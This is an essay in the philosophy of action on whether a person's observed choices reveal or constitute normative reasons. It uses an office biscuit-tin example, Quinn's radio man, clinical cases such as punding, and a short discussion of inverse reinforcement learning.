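# Whether observed behaviour can reveal a person's normative reasons

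## The question and its terms

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. People often try to find out what someone has reason to do by watching what she does. For example, they buy a friend the wine he usually orders, or judge a new bus route by whether passengers use it. Philosophers of action ask whether this step from behaviour to reasons is sound. The question also matters in economics and machine learning, where researchers have built methods on a similar step.

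Suppose an office worker's department keeps a shared tin of biscuits beside the kettle. Over ten working afternoons, she takes a biscuit on seven and none on the other three. What does this show about what she has reason to do? Two tempting answers each conflate several questions, which can be separated only by using terms carefully. One is that she must have some reason to take a biscuit, since she keeps doing it. The other is that the record doesn't show this, since people repeatedly do many things they have no reason to do.

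### Behaviour, dispositions and preferences

Her *behaviour* is what a colleague at the next desk could record: a biscuit on seven afternoons, none on three, and what else was on offer. Her *disposition to choose* is her tendency to pick one option over others in given circumstances, whether or not she values that option. The disposition also covers afternoons outside the record, such as tomorrow's, and ten observations are weak evidence for it. If every afternoon were an independent draw with the same chance of a biscuit, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 35% to about 93%.

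"Seven in ten" also leaves open what kind of tendency she has. Her choices may be random, like tosses of a weighted coin, or she may follow a fixed rule, such as taking a biscuit unless lunch was late, and the colleague may not know when she had lunch. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods economists and engineers use to infer preferences from choices, and describe the second picture as the usual one in the economic work. There the chooser takes the best action each time, and her choices look random only because the observer sees less than she does. This is an assumption of the model, and the observed choices are consistent with either picture.

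A *revealed preference* is a preference defined by, or inferred from, a pattern of choices. The simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) is that one option is at least as good as another for a person if she chooses it from some set that also contains the other. In the case of the tin, she has sometimes taken a biscuit when she could have gone without, and sometimes gone without when she could have had one. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other, and the rule oddly implies that she is indifferent. To preserve the seven-to-three margin, an observer must count frequencies or divide the options more finely ("a biscuit after a late lunch"), and either change requires an assumption that the record of her choices doesn't supply.

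An *attitudinal preference* is a preference understood as a state of mind, which a person can report and can fail to act on. The office worker may sincerely say that she would rather get through the afternoon without a biscuit, and then take one, so that her revealed preference conflicts with her attitudinal preference. She may also prefer shortbread to ginger nuts but make no choice that shows it, because somebody else is buying the biscuits that month. Manners can also hide a preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a dinner guest, Erna, politely goes without when only one apple remains in the bowl, though she would take the apple if there were also an orange.

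Philosophers of economics disagree about which of the two notions of preference economists use. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and other mental states in social science are real phenomena, on a par with the electrons of physics. They contrast it with behaviourism, the view that these states only redescribe behaviour. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends an essentially behavioural reading. The dispute concerns only the technical term. As Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, a behaviourist economist can still mean a state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. Both notions can be useful, but someone might establish a revealed preference and then draw conclusions that only an attitudinal preference would support.

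### Reasons

A *motivating reason* is a consideration that a person acted on. The office worker's might be that she is hungry and dinner is four hours away, or that the tin gives her an excuse to leave her desk. Some facts explain what she does without being her reasons. The tin is beside the kettle, so she passes it whenever she makes tea, and this may explain most of the biscuits she eats, although she has never thought about it. On some afternoons she may take a biscuit without acting on any consideration.

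A *normative reason* is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. One fact can both favour an action and motivate the person who performs it. In the entry's example, a Chancellor taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may favour it and may also be why she introduces it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to do so. Someone who saw only the signing of the tax into law could not tell the two Chancellors apart, and the colleague watching the tin is in much the same position.

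Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts. If the office worker eats the biscuits because she wrongly believes they are full of fibre, the supposed fibre motivates her but gives her no normative reason to eat them. Many philosophers therefore distinguish objective reasons, which depend on how things are, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the person knows or believes. If the bakery has started using nuts without her knowledge, and she has an undiagnosed nut allergy, she has a strong objective reason not to eat the biscuits but, so far, no subjective one. A person's choices can respond only to information that has somehow reached them, so her eating seven biscuits cannot show whether she has this objective reason.

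A *pro tanto reason* is a reason that has some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. The office worker has a reason to take a biscuit because it would taste good, and a reason not to because two colleagues have not had one yet. Both are still reasons, whichever is stronger. The question is therefore only whether her pattern of choice shows, or makes it the case, that she has *some* reason to take a biscuit. She might have such a reason and still do better not to take one.

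### Three claims

The *constitutive claim* is that a disposition to choose is, or by itself gives, a normative reason. If it is true, the office worker has some reason to take a biscuit today simply because she tends to take one. The *evidential claim* is that choices are evidence of reasons that have some other source, such as her hunger or the pleasure of eating. The *recovery claim* is that an observer can work out a person's preferences from her behaviour. This claim would make sense even if there were no normative reasons.

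Suppose that the biscuits do her good. She eats lunch at eleven, gets tired by three, and has found over the months that a biscuit keeps her going until six. A colleague who knew nothing about her lunch hour could fairly treat her habit as a sign that the biscuits benefit her, so the evidential claim holds for her. The constitutive claim is a separate matter, because the habit can outlast the benefit. Suppose her lunch moves to one o'clock, and she no longer gets tired in the afternoon or much enjoys the biscuits, but she keeps taking them out of habit for a fortnight. If the constitutive claim is true, she has a little reason to take a biscuit throughout that fortnight, whereas if it is false, she has the habit but no reason.

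Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, take the second side. They discuss Warren Quinn's imagined man who turns on every radio he sees, with no further aim, and they hold that merely being disposed to act in some way does not count at all in favour of the rationality of acting that way. Their thesis is about pro tanto subjective reasons, so they deny the disposition even a small weight. Ordinary talk gives them some weak support. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, people rarely accept "Because I preferred to do this" as giving a reason, and a preference is already more than a habit. The support is weak because an answer can be unhelpful in conversation and still be true.

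The recovery claim can fail even when her preference is clear to her. Suppose she does not care for biscuits. She wants ten minutes of company by the kettle, and she takes a biscuit because it would look odd to stand there without one. To the colleague at the next desk she seems to like biscuits, and as long as the tin and the company come together, watching her for more afternoons will not show which of them she wants. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives a more dramatic case. A man who joins a riot against the government reveals, as a truism, that he would rather riot than not. This does not show that he wants a change of government, since he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. In the same way, the office worker reveals that she would rather take a biscuit than not in her circumstances, and the colleague wanted to know more than that. The evidential claim may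 still hold, however. Somebody who makes the trip seven times in ten probably gets something from it, so the colleague can conclude that something counts in favour of the trip without knowing what it is.

An observer can also identify a person's preference without learning whether she has reason to act on it. Suppose the colleague moves the tin, changes the brand, sends the company away and asks questions, until he has established that she prefers a biscuit to none. Suppose, too, that the preference is left over from childhood advertising and would be just as strong whatever the biscuits did to her. He has learned nothing about whether she has reason to eat biscuits, unless people have reason to satisfy their preferences. Someone who thinks they do can infer a reason directly from her preference, while someone who disagrees needs a separate argument that her preferences track what is worth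 having.

The constitutive claim could be true even if the other two were false. A colleague who had established her tendency would then already have found a reason, without needing to know what she prefers. Her tendency might still be no evidence of what is good for her.

The evidential and constitutive claims remain separate even if a reason is evidence about what one ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons describes Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star's proposal that a reason to act *is* evidence that one ought to act in that way. On their view, if the office worker's record is evidence that she ought to take a biscuit, it is also a reason to take one, which makes the two claims look the same. But the record would be a reason only because it indicates other facts, such as the early lunch. Once she knew that the early lunches had stopped, the record would no longer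 be evidence, and so no longer a reason. On the constitutive claim, the disposition gives a reason by itself, and Kearns and Star's view does not establish that.

### Who relies on the step

Economists who measure welfare by choice openly rely on it. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their ownership and trading of cars under a very high tax on new ones, then computed the effects of other tax rates. The study found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, as judged by preferences inferred from what people bought. The question bears most directly on philosophers who ground reasons in desire. On the Humean view, as Esterhazy (2013) presents it in *Reasons for Action*, desires are the only source of reasons, and the major Humean accounts of desire are "low-brow", meaning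 that a person can desire a thing without evaluating it as good. If a desire is little more than a disposition to act, then a tendency to take biscuits is close to being a desire for biscuits, and the Humean view comes close to the constitutive claim. Esterhazy argues that such desires cannot justify conduct. A Humean can also avoid the result by requiring more for a desire than a tendency to act.

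Engineers face the question when they build machines that learn goals by watching people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring, from observed behaviour, the reward function that the behaviour would serve. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and the engineer models the person as trying to make those numbers large over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. It also notes that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour. This is the colleague's difficulty with the biscuits and the company. Rawat and Rust describe a later use of IRL outside the laboratory, on 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and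 scenery.

Imagine that the office buys a robot to fetch snacks. Its makers could have it copy the office worker's past choices, so that it brings her a biscuit on about seven afternoons in ten. Engineers call this imitation learning, and it doesn't require assuming that she chooses well or even that she has a goal. With IRL, the robot would instead assign numbers to the biscuit, the walk and the company, and use them to decide what to do when the tin moves to another floor. These numbers start as a hypothesis about what she prefers, but once the robot uses them to fetch things for her, its makers are treating what she tends to pursue as worth bringing about for her.

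## Imagined and clinical cases of acting with no point in view

A clean test of the constitutive claim requires someone who is disposed to choose something when nothing else counts in favour of choosing it. The office worker is not quite such a case in the fortnight after her lunch hour moved, because she may still enjoy the biscuits a little or like the walk to the kettle, and either would give her a reason unrelated to habit. Philosophers have invented purer cases, and doctors have described patients who resemble them.

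### Mud, paint and radios

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines somebody who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Anscombe thinks a listener who took him seriously would keep trying to find out what he saw in the mud, which might be a symbol, for example, or a thing he could call his own. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* discusses the general claim behind the example, that a series of questions of the form "Why do you want x?" has to end in an answer that characterises x as desirable. On this view, it is idle or impossible to ask "why?" again after such an answer.

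In passages quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), Anscombe requires a person to see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". This must be one of the real forms of good, but he can be mistaken in thinking that the thing he wants has it. Someone who wants mud because he wrongly thinks it cures gout meets the requirement, since health is a real good. If someone can name nothing good about the mud, Anscombe concludes that we cannot make sense of him as wanting it. But her conclusion is about wanting, and he might still carry a saucer of mud home every evening. Whether his tendency to do so gave him a reason would remain an open question.

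Davidson, in a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), is more generous to odd desires. He mentions a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. For Davidson, a person acts for a reason when he has some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that his action is of that kind. Urges and passing fancies count as favourable attitudes. The paint drinker therefore acts for a reason, made up of his yen and his belief that the can contains paint. Davidson adds that any explanation of this sort justifies the action in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, because from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for it.

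This still falls short of the constitutive claim. Davidson is explaining what it is to act for a reason, so his subject is motivating reasons. Something can be said for an action from the agent's point of view even when nothing can really be said for it. A yen is also something the man feels. A reader inclined to grant him a very slight normative reason to drink the paint may be responding to the craving, which a bare tendency to drink paint would not include.

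In a 1993 essay quoted by Smithies and Weiss, Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state in which, whenever he sees that a radio near him is off, he tries, other things being equal, to get it turned on. This radio man has no craving, and he does not turn radios on in order to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn says that this is all there is to the state. Smithies and Weiss add that the man acts intentionally, since what he does depends on his beliefs and his other desires. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that they are wired up with explosives. They also assume that he has no tendency to feel good about turning radios on, and that turning them on is not a means to anything else.

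Quinn's argument can be set out in four steps, the second of which he leaves unstated:

1. The man's state consists entirely in a disposition to turn on radios that he sees to be off.
2. A state gives a person a reason to act only if it goes some way towards making the act sensible.
3. The disposition may help to explain, causally, why he turns on a particular radio, but it does nothing to make the act sensible.
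4. Therefore the disposition does not give him even a prima facie reason to turn on radios.

Quinn thinks the same holds for any attitude whose main function is to dispose a person to act. He is arguing against philosophers who take desires to be both attitudes of this kind and sources of reasons. According to Quinn, the man lacks the thought that his action leads to something good, but this is one of several competing accounts of what is missing.

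Quinn includes radios that the man could turn on without effort or sacrifice, which makes the case a stronger test. When an action requires effort or sacrifice, people who say that there is no reason to do it may only mean that the reasons are too weak to matter. When it requires neither, even the slightest reason would be decisive, so the man would be making a small mistake each time he left a radio off, which is hard to believe. Still, a defender of the constitutive claim will reject the third step, and Quinn supports it only with the case itself.

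### What the radio man finds on reflection

Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn, but instead of relying on intuition, they argue from a principle they call the reflective access constraint: a person has a reason to act in a certain way only if reflection alone would make it rational for him to believe he has one. Reflection here includes introspection and a priori reasoning, but not drawing conclusions from one's own observed behaviour.

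Suppose the radio man asks himself why he is turning on another radio. He does not feel like listening to it, he does not enjoy turning it on, and it does nobody any good. The only remaining candidate for a reason is his disposition to turn on radios, which Smithies and Weiss rule out on two grounds. He cannot discover the disposition by reflection and has to infer it from what he keeps doing, much as the colleague inferred the office worker's habit. And even if he knows about the disposition, it is not rational for him to think that it counts in favour of turning on radios. By contrast, a man attracted to turning on radios for its own sake would know about the attraction by introspection. Smithies and Weiss think he could also see, just by thinking about it, that the attraction gives him a reason.

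The claim that the man's disposition would not count in favour of the action, even if he knew about it, nearly restates Quinn's verdict, and a defender of the constitutive claim will deny it. The point about self-observation does not assume the verdict, but it depends on how this man knows about his disposition. Another man might sense his disposition directly, as people can sense that they are about to sneeze, without feeling for or against the action. This seems unlikely to give him a reason the first man lacked. If it does not, the self-observation point cannot be the whole explanation, and the argument also needs the more disputable first claim.

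The constraint has support from outside the theory of action. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess what is there more accurately than chance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who, without having to guess, finds himself with reliable beliefs about things in his blind field, such as that there is an X there. Smithies and Weiss hold that he has no reason for this belief unless he also has evidence that he is reliable, because nothing he can find on reflection supports it. They think the radio man's disposition likewise gives him no reason for action.

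Some philosophers hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer does not know that it is reliable. They will reject the verdict on the super-blindsighter, so the parallel gives them no grounds for accepting the constraint. But their view does not support the constitutive claim either. The super-blindsighter's beliefs are at least accurate, whereas the radio man's disposition does not track anything worth doing and so is not reliable.

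Smithies and Weiss also appeal to akrasia, which is acting or believing against one's own judgement of what is rational. It seems irrational to do something while doubting that it is rational. Without the constraint, people could have good reasons that reflection gave them no grounds to believe in, and acting on those reasons while doubting that they had them could be perfectly rational.

A common objection is that the constraint requires too much intellectual ability, since many people have reasons they cannot put into words. Smithies and Weiss reply that it concerns what a person's evidence makes it rational to believe, which may be more than the person can work out. Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that Moriarty is the murderer, though only Holmes can reason from it to that conclusion. A related objection is that the constraint leads to an infinite regress, because a reason to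 act requires a reason to believe one has it, which requires a further reason, and so on. Smithies and Weiss accept the regress but consider it harmless. Anyone with a reason to believe that it is raining also has a reason to believe that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end, but nobody has to form all those beliefs.

An objection about false theories of rationality is harder to answer. A student might hear excellent but misleading arguments for such a theory, and it might then seem rational for her to believe she has no reason to do something when she does have one. Smithies and Weiss reply that believing a false theory of rationality is never fully rational, because if it were, akrasia could be rational too. They soften this by saying that everyone falls short of perfect rationality. But their reply still implies that the student is less than perfectly rational for following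 the best arguments she has heard, and anyone who finds this implausible has a reason to doubt the constraint.

The argument is also limited because the constraint applies only to subjective reasons, which depend on the information a person has. Someone could defend the constitutive claim as a claim about objective reasons, and say that the man's disposition counts in favour of turning on radios whether or not he can know about it. The reflective access argument does not apply to that version, so the case against it has to rest on Quinn's intuition.

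### Very weak reasons

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), warns against relying heavily on intuitions that there is *no* reason to do something. In one of his examples, there is a reason for you to eat your car, because it contains iron, which you need. He suggests that this sounds absurd because of the way we talk about reasons. When people say that there is a reason to do something, others expect the reason to be worth considering, so a true statement about a very weak reason can sound false. The radio man may therefore have a reason so weak that "he has no reason" sounds true.

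Smithies and Weiss cite Schroeder in support of their view of Davidson's paint drinker. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that wanting to do something silly does not make it less silly. Smithies and Weiss reply that a felt yen to drink paint does give the man a reason, but that his reason not to make himself ill is much stronger. Saying that he has no reason to drink it is therefore strictly false, they think, but it conveys the truth that he has no reason strong enough to act on. Having explained away one "no reason" judgement, they can hardly ask readers to accept Quinn's at face value, so the reflective access constraint becomes more important to their case.

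The case in which turning on the radios has no downside partly answers Schroeder. A weak reason is easy to overlook when there are strong reasons on the other side, but it should be noticeable when everything else is equal. Suppose that the radio man stands between two switches that do nothing, and that he has a bare disposition to press the left one. If the disposition gives him even a tiny reason, he ought to press the left switch, and pressing the right one would be a slight mistake. Most people would probably say that it does not matter which he presses. This judgement is also an intuition, but the weakness of the supposed reason cannot explain it away, because here even a weak reason would settle what he ought to do. A determined defender can consistently insist that he ought to press the left switch, but this position has little to recommend it apart from saving the claim that the disposition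 gives him a reason.

### An under-described case

T. M. Scanlon used the radio man to argue that desiring something normally involves a tendency to see something good about it. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, object that readers have not been told enough about the man to draw any such conclusion.

He might have only a simple tendency. When he walks near a radio, his arm shoots out, his fingers close on the knob and his wrist turns, as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand. Copp and Sobel agree that he would not desire to turn on radios, any more than people desire to blink. But they deny that a favourable judgement is what is missing. Suppose he also keeps thinking how nice it would be if every radio were on. This could be a second symptom of his obsession, and a brain tumour might even be causing both.

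Alternatively, he might have a much richer set of tendencies, so that he thinks about turning on radios, plans to do it, and objects when people get in his way. Copp and Sobel think it is then as natural to say that he wants to turn them on as to say that an infant wants its mother to cuddle it, although the infant has no notion of a reason or of anything being good. The man may protest that he has no desire to turn on radios. They compare this with an ex-smoker who feels an urge to smoke but says she has no desire for a cigarette, meaning that she does not endorse the desire she has.

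They also suggest why the case might mislead us. Such an urge is unusual in a grown man, we expect adults to control such urges, and we expect anyone who wants a radio on to want it for something else, such as music. Any of these could make the man seem to lack a desire even if he had one. Wanting a thing for no further reason is not odd in general. A woman who takes a short cut through a garden may stop to smell a rose just because she feels like it. Scanlon himself allows that her urge might give her a minor reason, and Copp and Sobel argue that wanting some coffee ice cream is at least as good a reason to have some.

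Their criticism helps desire-based theories of reasons more than it helps the constitutive claim. Copp and Sobel say that desiring something is more than being disposed to choose it, and involves being drawn to it or caring about it. The woman in the garden is attracted to the rose. If the richer description of the radio man includes a similar attraction, he may well have a reason, but he no longer has only a disposition. If it includes planning and persistence without any attraction or caring, it is much less clear that Copp and Sobel's examples support giving him a reason. Smithies and Weiss's version is close to this second case. Their radio man uses his beliefs intelligently, unlike someone blinking, but he feels nothing for what he does.

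### Coherent eccentrics

The strangeness of the radio man's behaviour may also affect how people judge him. Sharon Street's work on strange preferences is relevant here. She discusses a man, imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way except when they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Many philosophers respond that he obviously has a reason to avoid the agony, whatever he cares about.

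Street argues that we should first imagine in detail a person who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports one of her versions of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting that he booked an agonising operation for that day. His earlier selves are in effect plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, and our unease about him may really be unease about this conflict. But if someone is coherently indifferent to his pain on Tuesdays, fully understands what it will be like, and remains indifferent when Tuesday comes, Street holds that he has no reason to avoid it. She thinks a person's reasons depend on the evaluative outlook he happens to start from, and that this man seems mistaken only because he is so unlike us.

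If Street is right, a man could have reason to turn on every radio he saw, provided he valued having radios on, took this to matter, and still valued it after thinking it through. We could find his outlook ridiculous, but that would not entitle us to say that he had no reason to act on it. But Quinn's radio man does not value having radios on. He has an eccentric tendency with no values behind it, so Street's defence of eccentric values does not apply to him.

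Her argument does show that the oddness of turning on radios cannot be why Quinn's man lacks a reason. Someone who does something ordinary without seeing any point in it should therefore lack a reason too. If the office worker no longer enjoys biscuits, gets nothing else from them and sees nothing good in taking them, she is in the same position as Quinn's man, even though nobody in the office would find her behaviour strange.

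### Whether the radio man has a desire

Philosophers who think that reasons come from desires can avoid Quinn's argument by denying that the radio man desires to turn on radios. If he doesn't, he is not a counterexample to their view. Quinn was unsure whether the man's state was a desire, but said that it could not give him reasons either way.

Smithies and Weiss argue that the radio man's state is not a desire. They say we ordinarily understand desires as giving people reasons as well as moving them to act. On their view, a basic desire, one not held for any further reason, always gives a person some reason to do the thing desired. The radio man has no reason to turn on radios, so he has no basic desire to do so. He has no other kind of desire to do so either, because turning them on is not a means to anything. They classify his state as a "motivational state", a broader category that includes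 whatever combines with a creature's picture of the world to produce behaviour.

If a state counted as a desire only when it gave a reason, the desire-based view would be true by definition. Smithies and Weiss avoid this problem by identifying basic desires independently of reasons, as feelings of attraction or aversion or dispositions to have such feelings. The philosopher and the radio man can then settle whether the radio man has a desire by finding out how he feels, without first agreeing about his reasons.

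Copp and Sobel would probably still object. They ask how we could explain a man's intentionally turning on one radio after another if he had no desire to do it. Replying that he is in a motivational state answers the question, but it means accepting that people can act intentionally on something other than a desire. An observer then cannot infer a desire from intentional behaviour, and would need to know what the person felt. The reply therefore protects desire-based theories by separating desires from dispositions to choose, but those theories then no longer support the constitutive claim.

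David Lewis's "madman" is another problem for the constitutive claim. He sometimes feels pain as other people do but is not in the least motivated to get rid of it. Smithies and Weiss go further and imagine that he pursues pain, although it feels awful and he dreads it. They say he has good reason to avoid the pain, even though he is motivated to pursue it. If a disposition to choose were a reason, he would also have some reason to seek out the pain, just because he tends to do so. This is harder to accept than the claim that someone disposed to turn on a radio has a slight reason to do it.

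### Versions of the claim that survive

These cases count most strongly against the version of the constitutive claim about subjective reasons, which requires a bare disposition to make an action rational in light of what the person knows. Anyone who accepts the reflective access constraint, and agrees that the radio man finds nothing in favour of his action on reflection, has to reject this version. The version about very weak objective reasons is consistent, and none of the arguments refutes it. But its defenders have to say that the man between the two idle switches ought to press the left one, and that Lewis's madman has a little reason to hurt himself.

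Other versions are more plausible because they say that a disposition gives a reason when the person also feels attracted to the option, cares about it, or values it. But if the felt attraction would give the same reason without the disposition, as Smithies and Weiss hold, the disposition contributes nothing by itself. Defenders of the constitutive claim would have to show that the disposition adds something to the attraction.

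A disposition can also affect what a person has reason to do without being a reason to act on it. The radio man has good reason to keep away from a hospital ward at night, because he knows that if he sees a radio there, he will turn it on. According to Copp and Sobel, Scanlon allows that a nagging desire can give someone an indirect reason to satisfy it, since this will restore his peace of mind. But because the benefit is the relief, he would have just as much reason to get rid of the desire some other way. Quinn rules out even this indirect reason by stipulating that the man has only the disposition, so leaving a radio off does not bother him.

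### Patients and laboratory animals

Few people know anyone like the radio man, but several groups of people repeatedly act without any evident point. Their accounts of these actions include details missing from the invented case.

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described what he called utilisation behaviour in patients with frontal lobe damage. When he presented everyday objects without telling the patients to do anything, they picked them up and used them. One patient, given a pair of spectacles, put them on, and when offered a second pair, put those on over the first. Lhermitte thought that the frontal lobes normally restrain this tendency to use objects, and that the damage had released it.

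Lhermitte's patients closely resemble Quinn's man in one respect, because the sight of an object sets off a skilled and appropriate action that serves no apparent purpose, as the sight of a silent radio does for him. But when Lhermitte asked his patients to explain, they said that he had held the objects out to them and they had thought they were supposed to use them. If that was true, they had an ordinary motivating reason. They may also have made it up afterwards to account for something they had found themselves doing. Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) later described a patient who used objects that were merely lying within reach while he was busy with other tests, so he is less likely to have thought he was being asked to use them.

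These patients also responded to whatever was in front of them, whereas the radio man has a lasting tendency to act on one kind of thing and will go into another room to do so. They are therefore closer to the man in Copp and Sobel's simpler version of the case, whose arm shoots out as he passes a radio. Most people would be reluctant to say that the second pair of spectacles gave the patient any reason to put it on. But this reluctance is weak evidence against the constitutive claim, because its defenders can reply that the patient was hardly choosing.

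Punding is a more persistent behaviour, consisting of long bouts of repetitive activity with no useful result, such as sorting small objects or taking machines apart. The psychiatrist Gösta Rylander introduced the word, slang among Swedish users of stimulant drugs, into the medical literature in 1972. Punding also occurs in some people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that replace or imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that the disease depletes. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. From a group of 123 patients at a Parkinson's clinic, Evans and colleagues (2004) interviewed the 50 on high doses and identified punding in 17, about 14% of the whole group. Miyasaki and colleagues (2007) found it in only 1.4% of the patients they surveyed.

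The patients in the study by Evans and colleagues recognised that their activity was disruptive and unproductive, which is close to what the radio man concludes on reflection. However, they became irritable and unhappy when relatives tried to make them stop, and clinicians often describe people who pund as fascinated by the objects they handle. A fascinated person is not indifferent to what he is doing. On Smithies and Weiss's view, a patient who felt drawn to sorting buttons for its own sake would have some reason to sort them, even if he knew it was a waste of an afternoon. Punding therefore shows that people can persist in things they consider pointless, but it does not show that they do so without feeling.

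The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have studied how motivation relates to pleasure, mostly in animals. They distinguish "wanting", the process that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", its pleasure in getting the reward. In one line of experiments, they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not fed them, but they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when sugar solution reached their tongues. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the rats still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. In other experiments, extra dopamine activity made rats and mice work harder for sweet food without increasing these signs of pleasure.

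Rats cannot report how they feel, so these conclusions depend on treating lip-licking as a sign of pleasure. The rats that worked harder still liked the food, so the experiments show that wanting can increase without an increase in liking, but not that wanting can occur without any liking. A human study by Lamb and colleagues (1991) comes closer to showing that. Five volunteers with a history of heroin use could press a lever to earn injections of morphine. They kept pressing for the lowest dose but not for a placebo, although they reported no more effect from the dose than from the placebo.

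Even this falls short of Quinn's case. Smithies and Weiss distinguish enjoying something from feeling attracted to the prospect of it, and they think the attraction is what gives people reasons. A person can crave a drug he will not enjoy. The volunteers reported getting nothing from the lowest dose, but they may still have felt drawn to the next injection as they pressed the lever. The radio man feels no such attraction, and ratings of a drug's effects after an injection cannot show whether the volunteers felt any.

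A family deciding whether to clear away the buttons a relative sorts faces a practical version of Quinn's question. They would have reason to leave the buttons if he found sorting soothing, or if stopping would distress him. If neither were true, and he would turn just as contentedly to something else, it is hard to see why his tendency to sort them should matter to their decision.

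## Philosophical accounts of what makes a disposition matter

If Quinn's radio man has no reason to turn on radios, philosophers who think that ordinary desires give people reasons must explain what ordinary people have that he lacks. This is difficult partly because his disposition fits a common view of desire. According to *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017), most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially states that motivate action, and standard views of decision making in philosophy and economics build on this assumption. The main rival view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that someone who desires a thing sees it as good in some way.

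Philosophers have made four main proposals about what must be added to a bare disposition for it to matter: an evaluation, a feeling of attraction, the capacity to survive informed deliberation, and a wider set of dispositions. Under each proposal, the colleague who watches the biscuit tin would have to find out something different about the office worker.

### Seeing something good in the act

Quinn himself holds that a tendency cannot make an act sensible unless the person thinks that the act or its result is good, or that it takes him away from something bad. A man who notices himself heading for a radio but has no such thought knows only where he is going.

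Joseph Raz builds a similar condition into desire itself. In the reconstruction of his view in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (Chang 2004), Raz separates urges, which assail people and are outside their control, from desires proper, which last only as long as the person believes the thing desired is good in some way. He concludes that desires cannot add to a person's reasons. If a woman wants to see an exhibition because she believes it is worth seeing, the exhibition's merits give her a reason to go, and treating her desire as a further reason would count those merits twice. Dancy's remark that wanting to do a silly thing does not make it less silly covers the opposite case, in which the thing desired has no merits. Tanyi, in *Reason and Desire*, calls the reasoning about double counting the argument from reason-based desires.

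T. M. Scanlon holds that a person can desire something without believing that he has a reason to pursue it. His attention need only keep returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. A man who wants a new computer may keep thinking about its features, each of which seems to be a reason to buy it, while believing that his old computer does everything he needs. Scanlon says that the desire gives this man no reason to buy the computer. Any reason he has comes from a fact about the computer, such as that he would write faster with it.

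Chang explains that Scanlon does give desires two lesser roles. A desire can be a condition on other reasons. Many careers are worthwhile, for example, but a person has good reason to choose only among those that appeal to her. A desire can also be evidence of a reason, which is the evidential claim applied to desires instead of choices. Her wish to be a philosopher may indicate that she has a reason to become one, without being that reason.

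Critics of these accounts point to people and animals that want things without evaluating them. Smithies and Weiss say that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of value. They also cite Nomy Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes morality requires him to turn Jim in. Chang describes a diabetic who is attracted by the taste of chocolate cake, although he knows from experience that he dislikes chocolate and knows that a single bite would put him in a fatal coma. She also describes a small child who wants mashed carrots but has no concept of a reason.

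Scanlon can answer the case of the diabetic by comparing it to a stick half under water, which still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. In the same way, the cake may still seem to the diabetic to have something in its favour. Chang replies that the look of the stick inclines us to judge that it is bent, whereas ice cream can attract us without inclining us to judge anything about reasons. She thinks some people do tend to find reasons for whatever attracts them, but that this habit is separate from the desire. She reports that Scanlon later allowed that his claim about all ordinary desires might have been too broad, though he still thought it true in general.

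The child is a harder case for Scanlon, because she cannot take anything to be a reason. An evaluative theorist could respond that seeing a thing as good does not require concepts. *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) describes desires in roughly this way, as states that represent the adaptive value of the available options and so can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. These states also include an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. The radio man might then have the urge without the representation of value. But adaptive value is not obviously the kind of goodness Quinn had in mind. And if the child's representation of the carrots as good uses no concepts and is something she feels, it is hard to distinguish from attraction.

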